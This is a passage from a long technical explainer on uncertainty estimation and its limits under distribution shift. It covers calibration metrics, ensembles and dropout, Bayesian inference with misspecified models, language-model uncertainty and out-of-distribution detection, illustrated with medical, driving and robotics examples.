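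A program can have a low ECE without being useful. If 10% of lesions are melanomas, a program that answers "not melanoma, 90%" for every lesion has an ECE of zero and finds no melanomas. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. It reflects both calibration and how well the program tells melanomas from other lesions.

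Temperature scaling is the simplest way to improve calibration. It divides all the scores by a constant T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(s_k/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled cases held out from training. In the first section's example, one score exceeded the seven others by 5, which gave its diagnosis a probability of about 95%. With T = 2, the gap falls to 2.5 and the probability to 64%. The order of the diagnoses does not change, so accuracy stays the same.

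The fitted T holds for cases like the held-out ones. Suppose the classifier is right about 64% of the time when its leading score is ahead by 5, so T = 2 is correct. At another hospital with a different camera, it might be right only 40% of the time for the same gap. The program would still give 64%, because T doesn't change with the image.

### Tests under distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. For the image tests, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The ensembles had ten members, and dropout used 128 passes per image. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of the ECE, in percentage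 points, across the distorted versions of the test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
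| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones. Ensembles held up best, and not simply because of their size, since doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help. Full variational inference did best under shift on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet. Restricting it to the last layer removed nearly all its benefit.

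Ensembles did not perform best on every dataset. On ad-click data, their median expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.0 points, against 9.7 for an ordinary network. Their confidence was also unreliable on a test with bacterial DNA that included classes absent from training. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes in data that hospitals encounter. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts. Four of the tasks were medical: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from different populations and equipment, and tissue slides with different staining. Ensembles of only three models improved calibration on both familiar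 and shifted data. Models adapted from foundation models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of adapted models did best overall.

Temperature scaling gave better calibration under shift when applied to each ensemble member before averaging, and better calibration on familiar data when applied to the average. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the set used for choosing T helped, with about one texture for every ten ordinary images. This probably works by making the model less confident in general, which suits shifted data because accuracy is lower there, but can make the model underconfident on familiar cases. For ensembles, the extra pictures often made calibration worse.

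*Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) found that ensembles, with or without dropout, were better calibrated than dropout alone when outlining tumours. The outlines became much less accurate on images from another dataset, but accuracy was lowest where uncertainty was highest, so a doctor could at least see which parts to check.

The evidence from driving is less favourable. Landgraf and colleagues adapted the smallest version of SAM2, a foundation model for images, to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They trained it on ordinary scenes, then tested it on ordinary scenes and on scenes with synthetic rain and fog. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 77% in ordinary scenes to 47% in rain and 54% in fog. Their sub-ensemble had ten output networks on one shared encoder, and they did not test a full ensemble.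 They also tried test-time augmentation, which averages predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of the image.

| Method | ECE, ordinary scenes (%) | ECE, rain (%) | ECE, fog (%) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.95 | 5.09 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.76 | 0.84 | 7.46 | 203 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 1.30 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 656 |
| Sub-ensemble, ten heads | 0.65 | 7.07 | 4.82 | 315 |
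| Evidential network | 4.97 | 12.24 | 14.26 | 73 |

The sub-ensemble had the best calibration in ordinary scenes but was worse than a single pass in both rain and fog. Test-time augmentation was the best method in rain and the second worst in fog. A developer who picked the best method in ordinary scenes, or even in rain, would have chosen badly for fog. These figures average over pixels, so large areas such as road and buildings count for much more than a distant pedestrian.

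A car can also use uncertainty to rank the parts of an image, so calibration is not the only useful property. Landgraf and colleagues called a pixel uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for that image, which makes half of all pixels uncertain. In fog, this threshold flagged 89% of the sub-ensemble's wrong pixels, compared with 80% for a single pass. In ordinary scenes, it flagged 51% of the evidential network's wrong pixels, about what chance would give.

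Uncertainty estimates for numerical predictions can also become unreliable when the data shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested methods that predict a range for a quantity. On familiar data, the ranges from dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks contained the true value 96% of the time on average. Under the hardest shift, none of the methods that gave a range for every case kept its intended coverage.

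### Language and vision-language models

Uncertainty is harder to define for large language models because they can word the same answer in many ways. They produce text in pieces called tokens and compute a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D work like a classifier's output, and testers can compute their ECE in the same way. For free text, multiplying the token probabilities gives only the probability of one exact wording. This probability falls as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens with a probability of 95% each give about 60%. It is also split between wordings that mean the same, such as "fracture of the left radius" and "broken left radius". Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities corrects for length but not for this split.

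A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, even when the provider does not reveal token probabilities. But the model generates this figure as text, like the rest of the answer, and answers marked "90%" may not be right 90% of the time. Testers have to check this on questions with known answers, and again for new kinds of question.

The third approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how far the answers agree. Suppose a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes an object in the road as "a plastic bag" four times, "a carrier bag" three times and "a rock" three times. The entropy is 1.57 bits if these count as three different answers, but 0.88 bits if they are grouped by meaning into seven bags and three rocks. The entropy after grouping is called semantic entropy. Calculating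 it requires a second program, often another language model, to decide which answers mean the same.

All ten answers come from one set of weights, so their spread does not measure disagreement among candidate models. If the model has learned to describe pale, crumpled shapes as bags, it may call a rock a bag all ten times, giving an entropy of zero. Agreement also depends on the randomness setting, and with no randomness the answers will be nearly identical whatever the model has learned.

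Developers can apply the Bayesian approximations to language models too, but usually only to a small part of the network. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) compares methods on models with LoRA layers, which are small sets of extra weights for adapting a large model to a task. It uses 20 dropout passes through these layers, a Laplace approximation restricted to them, and ensembles of three. The dropout and Laplace versions keep the weights from the original training fixed, so their estimates leave out uncertainty about those weights.

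Some evidence on vision-language models comes from classification. The foundation models that Roschewitz and colleagues adapted included the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to match pictures with captions. The adapted models were better calibrated under shift, but they used a conventional classifier on top of the encoder, so the result does not show that a chatbot's description of the same image would be well calibrated.

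### How many passes a system can afford

A car that processes ten images a second has 100 milliseconds for each. On the data-centre processor that Landgraf and colleagues used, only one pass through a street scene of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels fits into that time. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.8 metres during a single pass, 4.4 metres while the sub-ensemble runs and 9.1 metres during ten dropout passes. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) concluded that repeated passes were a major obstacle for safety-critical systems with tight time limits.

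Smaller images take much less time to process. On indoor pictures of 640 by 480 pixels, a single pass took 9 milliseconds, the sub-ensemble 55 and ten dropout passes 125. Ensemble members can also run at the same time on separate processors, which is faster but needs more hardware and power. Running the early layers once and repeating only the last ones also saves time, but it ignores any uncertainty in the features.

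The number of passes needed depends on the required precision. Michelmore and colleagues defined a car's confidence in a steering decision as the share of sampled networks that would steer within a small angle of the chosen direction. To estimate this share to within θ, with a probability of at most γ of a larger error, it is enough to take

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

samples. An error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% certainty takes 185 samples. Ten samples guarantee only 43 points. The formula is cautious, and other sampling schemes may need fewer. But extra samples only measure the approximate posterior more precisely. They do not bring it closer to the true one.

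The amount of computation multiplies when several stages of a system use sampling. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated drone that used 32 dropout passes for perception and fed each result to five control networks, giving 160 predictions per image. On the harder of two sets of tracks, it flew through 9.2 gates on average, against 6.0 for a version that also made 160 predictions but used no dropout in perception. The first version's calibration error was about five times as high, however, so better-calibrated uncertainty does not explain its better flying.

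Diagnostic systems usually have more time than cars. At the speed measured on the indoor pictures, ten passes through each of 300 slices of a scan would take about half a minute, which is acceptable for most reports but not for guiding a needle. A hospital can therefore run a full ensemble where a car may not be able to. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first five members, so computing time beyond that would probably help more elsewhere, for example in processing the images at higher resolution.

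## What Bayesian reasoning does when every available model is wrong

More computing time brings an estimate closer to the exact posterior, but the exact posterior can be badly wrong if the truth is not among the candidates. Suppose a diagnostic program includes only two diseases, A and B, and gives them equal probability before any tests. It checks for four independent findings, each with a probability of 0.10 under A and 0.02 under B. A patient has all four findings but neither disease.

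The probability of all four findings is 1 in 10,000 under A and 1 in 6.25 million under B. Bayes' rule gives:

P(A | findings) = (0.5 × 0.10⁴) / (0.5 × 0.10⁴ + 0.5 × 0.02⁴) = 625/626 ≈ 99.8%

Both diseases explain the findings badly, but A explains them 625 times as well as B. The posterior depends only on that ratio, because the denominator includes only the listed candidates. A doctor who saw only the 99.8% posterior would not know that the findings are a one-in-10,000 event even if the diagnosis is right.

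### Closed, complete and open lists of models

In 1994, the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three settings, writing M for the list of candidate models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines all three. In an M-closed setting, the true model is on the list, but nobody knows which model it is. In an M-complete setting, researchers can conceive of the true model but leave it off the list, for example because it takes too long to compute. In an M-open setting, they know that the true model is missing and cannot write it down.

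*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not fully agree on the boundary between M-complete and M-open. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls any list of models that omits the true one M-open. When a patient has a disease nobody has described, a diagnostic program is in an M-open setting under any of these definitions.

Bayesian model averaging assumes an M-closed setting, in which one of the candidate models is true. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), the usual software makes this assumption by default. The resulting probabilities are hard to interpret when every candidate is false. In the obstacle-detector example, the single-rate structure had a posterior probability of 86%, but it is unclear what that figure means if engineers know that both structures are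 false.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews a defence of Bayesian inference that does not require a true model. The exact posterior scores higher than any other distribution on the objective that variational inference maximises. On this view, the posterior is a reasonable compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, even if every candidate model is false. But this defence does not support reading a posterior probability of 99.8% as the chance that the patient has disease A.

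### Why certainty grows

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a candidate Q is from the true distribution P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how the posterior behaves as data accumulate. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), he proved that it concentrates on the candidate model or models with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

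Each observation multiplies the odds between two candidates, Q₁ and Q₂, by their likelihood ratio. Over many observations from the true distribution P, the average logarithm of this ratio approaches KL(P ‖ Q₂) − KL(P ‖ Q₁). Any difference in divergence therefore makes the odds grow exponentially in favor of the candidate with the smaller divergence.

Suppose the patient has an unlisted disease, C, which causes each finding with probability 0.25, and the clinic keeps testing for more findings of the same kind. In natural logarithms, the divergence from the truth is 0.092 for A and 0.431 for B. A positive test multiplies the odds in favour of A by 5, and a negative one by about 0.92. If a quarter of the tests are positive, as expected under C, the odds reach about 870 to 1 after 20 tests and about 760,000 to 1 after 40, equivalent to a factor of about 1.4 per test. The additional tests therefore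 make the program more certain of A, even though the patient has C.

Misspecification can also make uncertainty intervals too narrow. Suppose a car averages repeated lidar measurements of a distance, assuming noise of 2 cm when rain has raised it to 6 cm. Its 95% intervals will contain the true distance only 49% of the time. More measurements narrow the intervals but don't improve this coverage, because the actual error and the stated error shrink at the same rate. As Jewson explains, ordinary Bayesian intervals have their stated coverage in large samples only if the model is correct.

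### Candidates that are equally wrong

Two candidates can also be equally far from the truth. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, considered a fair coin and two models of it, one with a 40% chance of heads and one with a 60% chance. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. If the models start at 50% each, a surplus of 12 heads is enough to push the second above 99%. With 1,000 tosses, the posterior is between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets, and with a million tosses in 0.9%. In the rest, one false model has more than 99%, and which one it is depends on chance, although many people would expect both to stay near 50%.

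If one model is slightly less wrong than the other, Bayesian model selection will favor it given enough data. But when Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% model with a 42% model, the worse of the two still received more than 99% of the posterior probability in 14.8% of datasets with 1,000 tosses. They concluded that Bayesian model selection can become overconfident before it has enough data to be reliable.

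They think this explains a familiar problem in evolutionary biology. The first Bayesian estimate of a family tree for the great apes had a probability of 0.9999. Biologists now often report the probability of a branch only when it is below 100%, because most are 100%. Yet protein sequences and the DNA that encodes them can give different trees, each with very high probability. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) found the same pattern in prominent studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received nearly all the probability although other measures of fit showed no large differences between the models.

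### Exceptions to Berk's theorem

The theorem has conditions, and Berk himself gave an example in which the posterior never converges to a limiting distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a failure in an ordinary problem, fitting a curve to points. Half of their points were scattered around a flat line, and the other half lay exactly on it, all at one spot. The candidate models were polynomials of increasing complexity that assumed the same noise everywhere. The flat line was the closest candidate, and the prior gave it substantial weight, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complicated curves that predicted badly. Fitting only the scattered points worked well, so including the points that lay exactly on the line caused the failure. Grünwald and van Ommen noted that nobody yet knew how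 often this happens with real data.

When a system acts, the candidate model closest to the truth can also depend on how the system behaves. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that divergence has to be measured on the mix of actions the learner takes. For example, a car that always crosses wet bridges slowly will settle on the braking model that is least wrong at low speeds. That model may predict braking poorly when the car has to cross a wet bridge quickly.

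### Adding "something else"

An obvious fix for the diagnostic program is to add a third candidate, "something else", called a catch-all hypothesis. It needs a prior and a likelihood. Suppose the designers give it a prior of 1%, split the other 99% equally between A and B, and guess that an unlisted disease would cause each finding with probability 0.25. The catch-all's weight is 0.01 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.000039, and A's is 0.495 × 0.10⁴, or about 0.000050. The catch-all's posterior is then about 44%. With a prior of 0.1%, it is about 7%.

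The assumed likelihood matters even more:

| Probability of each finding under "something else" | Posterior with a 1% prior | Posterior with a 0.1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.15 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 93% | 56% |

The same four findings can therefore leave an unlisted disease almost ruled out or almost certain, depending on a number that nobody has measured. A clinic could estimate the prior by counting how many past patients in its records turned out to have an unlisted disease. It could estimate the likelihood from the same patients, but only for diseases that somebody eventually identified, and the next unlisted disease may look quite different from those.

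A catch-all is still better than none, because without it no finding can move any probability off the list. When the findings fit every listed disease poorly, the catch-all's posterior can at least serve as a warning, although its size should not be taken literally.

### Weakening the evidence and checking the fit

Tempering leaves the list alone and gives the data less weight. It raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

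p_η(w|D) ∝ p(w) p(D|w)^η

Setting the rate η to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the lidar example, with a weak prior, a rate of 1/9 triples the width of the intervals and restores their 95% coverage. But we can choose that rate only because we know the true noise in this example. Jewson notes that when a model has several parameters, a single rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty of all of them.

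Grünwald and van Ommen's Safe Bayes method sets the rate by testing how well the posterior predicts each data point from the earlier ones. In one run with 100 points, it set the rate to about 0.4, which removed most of the bad predictions. When the model was correct, it performed almost as well as ordinary Bayes. But tempering cannot add a disease that is missing from the model. With a rate of 0.5, the original program would still give disease A a 96% probability.

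Stacking weights models by how well their mixture predicts cases left out of the fitting. For the fair coin, it would give the 40% and 60% models about half the weight each, so the mixture would correctly predict 50%. Bayesian averaging would end up with one of the two. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for M-open settings. It requires many predictions for left-out cases, or an approximation to them, and its weights don't measure how probable each model is. A mixture's probabilities also stay within the range of its models' probabilities, so a mixture of A and B can never give a single finding a probability above 0.10. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) applies a similar idea to the parameters of one model, keeping them spread out when this improves predictions.

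A posterior predictive check tests directly for misspecification by comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. If the program simulated 10,000 patients with disease A, only about one would have all four findings, so the real patient would look unusual. This does not prove that the diagnosis is wrong, since a health service with 100,000 A patients would have about ten like this. The analyst also has to choose what to compare, and a check on the number of findings would miss an unusual order of symptoms.

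Testing a model on data simulated from itself may not reveal that the model is wrong. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* gives an example from the family tree of horseflies. All the parameter estimates were well calibrated in such tests, but a predictive check showed that the simulated trees had slightly different branch lengths from the fitted ones, a sign that the tree model was wrong.

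### Sets of probabilities and room for new categories

Designers who don't trust any single probability distribution can use a set of them, called a credal set. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car whose mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg. Engineers who know only this have no grounds for calling some masses more likely than others, so the system keeps the whole range. Robust planners then choose the action with the best worst case.

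Such ranges can be too wide to help a doctor, even when they accurately reflect what the designers know. If the catch-all's prior is between 0.1% and 1%, and the probability of each finding is between 0.15 and 0.50, its posterior is anywhere from 1% to 93%. A range can also exclude the truth, as a single number can, and a set of distributions over diseases A and B still leaves out disease C.

Nonparametric models let the number of categories grow with the data. In a common version based on the Dirichlet process, the probability that the next case belongs to a new category, before the program examines it, is

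α / (n + α)

Here n is the number of cases so far and α is a constant that controls how readily new categories appear. With α = 1, the probability is 1% after 99 cases and 0.01% after 9,999. It never reaches zero, but it keeps falling as cases accumulate, even if a new epidemic has just begun. The designers must also specify in advance what new categories tend to look like, so they still have to guess a likelihood, as they did for the catch-all. Jewson adds that flexible models can require a lot of computation and be hard to interpret, and that even very complex ones may be misspecified.

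### Theories of growing awareness

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's theory of "reverse Bayesianism", published in 2013, describes how beliefs should change when someone discovers a possibility they had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian updating removes possibilities that the evidence rules out, while reverse Bayesianism adds new ones and keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones. If a doctor who gave diseases A and B a 50% chance each learns that disease C exists and gives it 20%, A and B each fall to 40%.

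The 20% for C does not come from the theory, which applies only after somebody has discovered C. The theory's rule can also fail if the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities. For instance, if many patients diagnosed with A actually had C, A should lose more probability than B.

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had turned these theories into a practical way to train an agent. Their agent learns from rewards by trial and error, starting with a list of known states. When it reaches a state that is not on the list, it adds the state and assigns it the average value of the known states as a neutral starting point. Until it learns more about the new state, it chooses the action that is best on average across the known states.

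Zhu and colleagues proved a limit on the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that follows the best possible policy from the start. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

The total loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. The last term, added for unforeseen states, is no larger than the first only if the number of actions (A) is at least the number of steps per episode (H) times the number of states (S). This condition is demanding. With 100 states and ten steps per episode, the agent would need at least 1,000 possible actions. With only ten actions, the last term is ten times the first.

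The proof also needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the number of states is finite and that any action can lead from any state to any other with at least a small probability. As a result, the agent very probably finds every state within the first √T of T episodes, such as the first 100 of 10,000. The proof also assumes that unforeseen states are, with high probability, no better than the average known state. They may be much worse, and the agent learns this only by visiting them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a car approaching a collapsed bridge.

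### Robots that propose additions to their own models

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a household robot that tests possible additions to its model. If the robot can't complete a task with the facts it has, a language model generates possible missing facts, such as where an object might be or what a switch might do, along with a way to check each one. The planning software penalizes acting on an unchecked suggestion ten times as heavily as an ordinary action, which favors plans that check first. If a suggestion is false, the robot gets another and plans again.

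In one test, the robot had to bring a zero-sugar drink to a table. It guessed that the drink was in the refrigerator, picked up a can there, and saw from the label that it was the wrong kind. It then tried the kitchen island and found the right one. Another robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds without knowing what its "increase" button did. It guessed that each press added 10 seconds, saw that it added 5, and corrected its plan.

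Xiao and colleagues compared six planning methods in two simulated settings, one with blocks and machines of unknown function and one with eight household tasks in five houses. Planners that could not expand their models failed consistently. Planners did better when they added suggestions to their models as facts, and better still when they treated the suggestions as uncertain. Treating suggestions as uncertain also worked better in tests of five tasks in a real home, although the researchers repeated failed grasps until they succeeded and sometimes reset dropped objects by hand.

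The robot still made errors when it misread the evidence, such as mistaking a fish burger for a chicken burger. It also treats every suggestion as true, false or unknown rather than assigning it a probability, and Xiao and colleagues warn that this can make it too optimistic when mistakes are dangerous. The missing concepts must also appear in the task instruction. For example, the robot could tell that sugar content mattered because it was asked to fetch a zero-sugar drink, but a car in traffic gets no instruction that identifies the unfamiliar things it is about to meet.

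### When averaging does worse than a single network

Bayesian averaging can also fail when a good model is among the candidates. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very accurate but slow method. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was only 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

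A Bayesian average of networks can handle noisy images worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels of every training image are black, with a value of zero. The weights attached to them are multiplied by zero, so the training data don't affect them, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each network in the Bayesian average therefore has random weights there. These weights have no effect while the corners are black, but when a test image has noise in the corners, they carry it into the rest of the network. Ordinary training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes the unused ones towards zero, so the noise doesn't affect the single network.

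Izmailov and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond black pixels. It arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data:

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_m x_m = c₀

The data then cannot determine how the network should respond if that sum changes. Consistent with this, the Bayesian average did much worse when there was noise in the directions in which the digit images varied least, but the single network was hardly affected.

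This is the reverse of the problem Berk described, in which the posterior concentrates too firmly on a bad candidate. Here a good candidate is available, but the posterior fails to concentrate in some directions. Deep ensembles avoid this because each member is an ordinary trained network with small unused weights. They therefore perform well under shift partly because they differ from the exact posterior.

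Izmailov and colleagues addressed the problem with a new prior that keeps the first layer's weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It made the Bayesian average competitive with ensembles on many of the shifted tests, but on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast the average still did worse than a single network. The accurate sampling was so slow that they could test only small networks. The new prior assumes that directions that did not vary in training do not matter, which is reasonable for noise in the corner of a digit image but would be dangerous for a car camera if an obstacle appeared in a part of the image that never changed in training.

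## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A model's probabilities often don't reveal that an input is unfamiliar, so engineers add a separate check. Dietterich encountered this problem while working on stream insects. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies in freshwater streams every year, because the mix of species shows which pollutants have been in the water. Identifying the insects by eye is slow, so Dietterich and his colleagues at Oregon State University trained a program to do it from photographs. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (groups such as species or genera), and the program classified about 90% of test images correctly.

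A net held in a stream also collects leaves, twigs, worms and other insects. The United States alone has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect. The program's training had divided all possible images into 54 regions, one for each taxon, so it would assign even a leaf to one of them. The researchers hoped that such images would fall near the boundaries between regions and get low confidence. Some did, but a rule that rejected low-confidence images had an equal error rate of more than 20%, meaning that when its two error rates matched, it wrongly rejected more than 20% of the listed insects and wrongly accepted more than 20% of everything else. At a rate of 20%, a sample of 900 listed insects and 100 novel items would produce 180 false alarms and 80 correct alarms, and 20 novel items would be counted as listed insects.

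The group then tried putting a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector gives each input x an anomaly score A(x). If the score is above a threshold τ, the system rejects the input and passes it to a person or a fallback. Otherwise the classifier answers. In a test with letters, the researchers trained a detector on A and B and treated C to Z as novel. The detector did better than a method based on the classifier's confidence, but it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the novel letters.

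Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If familiar and novel scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 has to flag about 43% of familiar inputs to catch 95% of novel ones.

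### Anomaly scores

Most anomaly scores for neural networks use either the class scores s_k, which the softmax turns into probabilities p_k, or the features z, which are the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer.

| Anomaly score | Formula for A(x) | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max_k p_k | no class has a high probability |
| Maximum logit | −max_k s_k | no class has a high score |
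| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(s_k) | all the class scores are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) | the features are far from every class average |
| Density | −log p(x) | such inputs are rare in the training data |

The skin classifier in the first section scored eight diagnoses. It gave the leading diagnosis a probability of about 95% both for an image where that diagnosis scored 5 and the other seven scored 0 each, and for one where it scored −10 and the others scored −15 each. The maximum softmax probability is therefore the same for both images, but the energy is −5.0 for the first and 10.0 for the second. An energy threshold between these values would reject only the second image, as would a threshold between the maximum logits, 5 and −10.

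To use the Mahalanobis distance, engineers first train an ordinary classifier. They then compute the average features μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around these averages. A deviation adds less to the distance if the feature normally varies a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature, but only 0.25 in the second.

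Another kind of score measures how badly a network does at a side task. Dietterich describes an early example from NavLab, a self-driving van of the early 1990s. Its network computed a steering angle from a camera image and also produced a copy of the image. A poor copy suggested that the steering angle was unreliable. This method is hard to use with modern networks, because they may learn to compress and restore any image, including unfamiliar ones.

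### Open-set recognition

Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting inputs from any other class. Out-of-distribution detection often also covers known classes in new conditions, such as a stop sign in snow. A car should still recognise that sign, so rejecting every unusual input would make the car drive worse.

Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, argue that rejecting uncertain inputs is not enough, because a classifier can be confident about an unknown input. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using a single feature z, with cats near −1 and dogs near 1, and computes the probability of a dog as 1/(1 + exp(−4z)). It gives a typical dog a 98% probability of being a dog. It gives an airplane with z = 3 a probability of 99.999%, although the airplane is farther from every training example than any dog is. The classifier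 learned only where to put the boundary between cats and dogs, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on the softmax probability helped somewhat with unknown objects. But the threshold did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which networks confidently assign to classes they look nothing like. It also did not satisfy the formal definition of open-set recognition, which concerns the space far from any training data. Boult and colleagues reported in 2019 that researchers had developed algorithms with provable bounds on the risk from unknown classes, but considered these algorithms still inadequate, especially for deep networks.

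Unknown inputs close to the known classes are harder to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for novel categories so similar to known ones that a network confidently confuses the two. *GHOST* showed that results can also differ greatly between the known classes, so the average AUROC may be good even when many unknown inputs are accepted as members of one class. The paper's method fits a separate Gaussian to each class's features and adjusts the class scores accordingly.

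### Detecting a lack of familiarity

Novel images can lie closer to the centre of a network's feature space than the known classes do, rather than farther out as one might expect. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and tested it on all ten. Training had pulled the known classes outwards into six clusters, while most images from the other four classes stayed near the centre.

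Their explanation is that a network learns to detect patterns that help with its task, such as parts of the known objects, and novel objects contain fewer of these patterns. A known image activated about ten features above a given level, while a novel image activated about six. The class scores are weighted sums of the features, so they fall as well. If this hypothesis is right, a low maximum logit indicates that familiar features are missing, not that the network has detected new ones. An elephant would look novel because its head activates few familiar features, not because the network detects its trunk.

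Dietterich and Guyer blurred the objects in photographs from eight known classes to check that the missing features belonged to the objects, not the background. They recorded which features weakened, then examined those features in images of seven novel classes. In the most novel-looking image, the top class score was about 7.5 points lower than for a typical known image. Weak activation of features that normally detect the object and favour the class accounted for 6.2 of those points.

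If the hypothesis is right, the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which also counts features irrelevant to the class. It did on all five test sets. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.88 for the maximum logit and 0.60 for the Mahalanobis distance. On the harder of two tests with a thousand known and a thousand novel ImageNet classes, the figures were 0.73 and 0.52.

Detecting novelty by a lack of familiar features has weaknesses. Hiding part of a known object removes familiar features and can cause a false alarm. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects but not the novel ones, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. An unfamiliar addition may also go undetected, since an elephant with wings still has all the features of an elephant. If a street scene contains an ordinary car and an unknown object, the car alone can produce a high class score. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding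 each object first and scoring it separately, but this requires a program that can find objects it was never trained on.

Training on more classes improved the detection of novel ones. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.757. It rose to 0.886 when the network also learned 80 other classes, which the anomaly score ignored. The ten novel classes were still absent from training, but a network that has to distinguish 90 classes needs more specific features.

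### The case against current methods

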